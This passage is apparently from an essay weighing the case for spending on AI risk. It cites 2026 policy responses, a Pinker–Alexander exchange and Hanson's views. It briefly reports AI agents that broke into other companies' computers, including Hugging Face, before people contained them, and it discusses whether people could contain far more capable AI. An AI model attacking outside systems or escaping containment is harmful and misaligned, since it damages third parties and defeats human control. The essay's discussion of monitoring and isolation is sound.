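The objection is strongest for charities and donors who already support other urgent causes. It matters less when the money would otherwise pay for more AI development. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would take money from AI companies, not from malaria treatment or nuclear disarmament.

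### Whether the case still depends on precedents

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the case for spending on AI risk rested mostly on theory and precedents. Governments and companies now have direct tests and real incidents to respond to. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists several responses from the autumn of 2026 that someone could support without having a view on precedents such as gorillas or Cortés. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and Google restricted access to a new Gemini model over safety concerns. Chris Painter of METR testified to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents.

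The public argument has changed too. Steven Pinker recently objected that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to dull humans, clever humans and finally AI. Alexander argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He doesn't defend the comparison with animals. His argument is simpler than the one from evolution, but it covers only ability, not what AI would want or whether people could control it.

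Hanson told AI Impacts that people should deal with concrete problems once they appear. AI agents that break into other companies' computers are a concrete problem, so his rule now supports some of the spending. In 2022 he wrote that no current AI system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. That may still be true, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't trying to seize lasting control. But even someone who thinks AGI is a century away has a reason to pay for better isolation and monitoring of agents today.

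The case for spending on these purposes no longer depends on precedents, but the case for other research still partly does. People contained the agents in July, but tests on current systems can't show whether people could contain an AI far more capable than humans, because no such AI exists to test. Anyone who funds research on that problem now has to rely partly on theory, trends and comparisons with the past.
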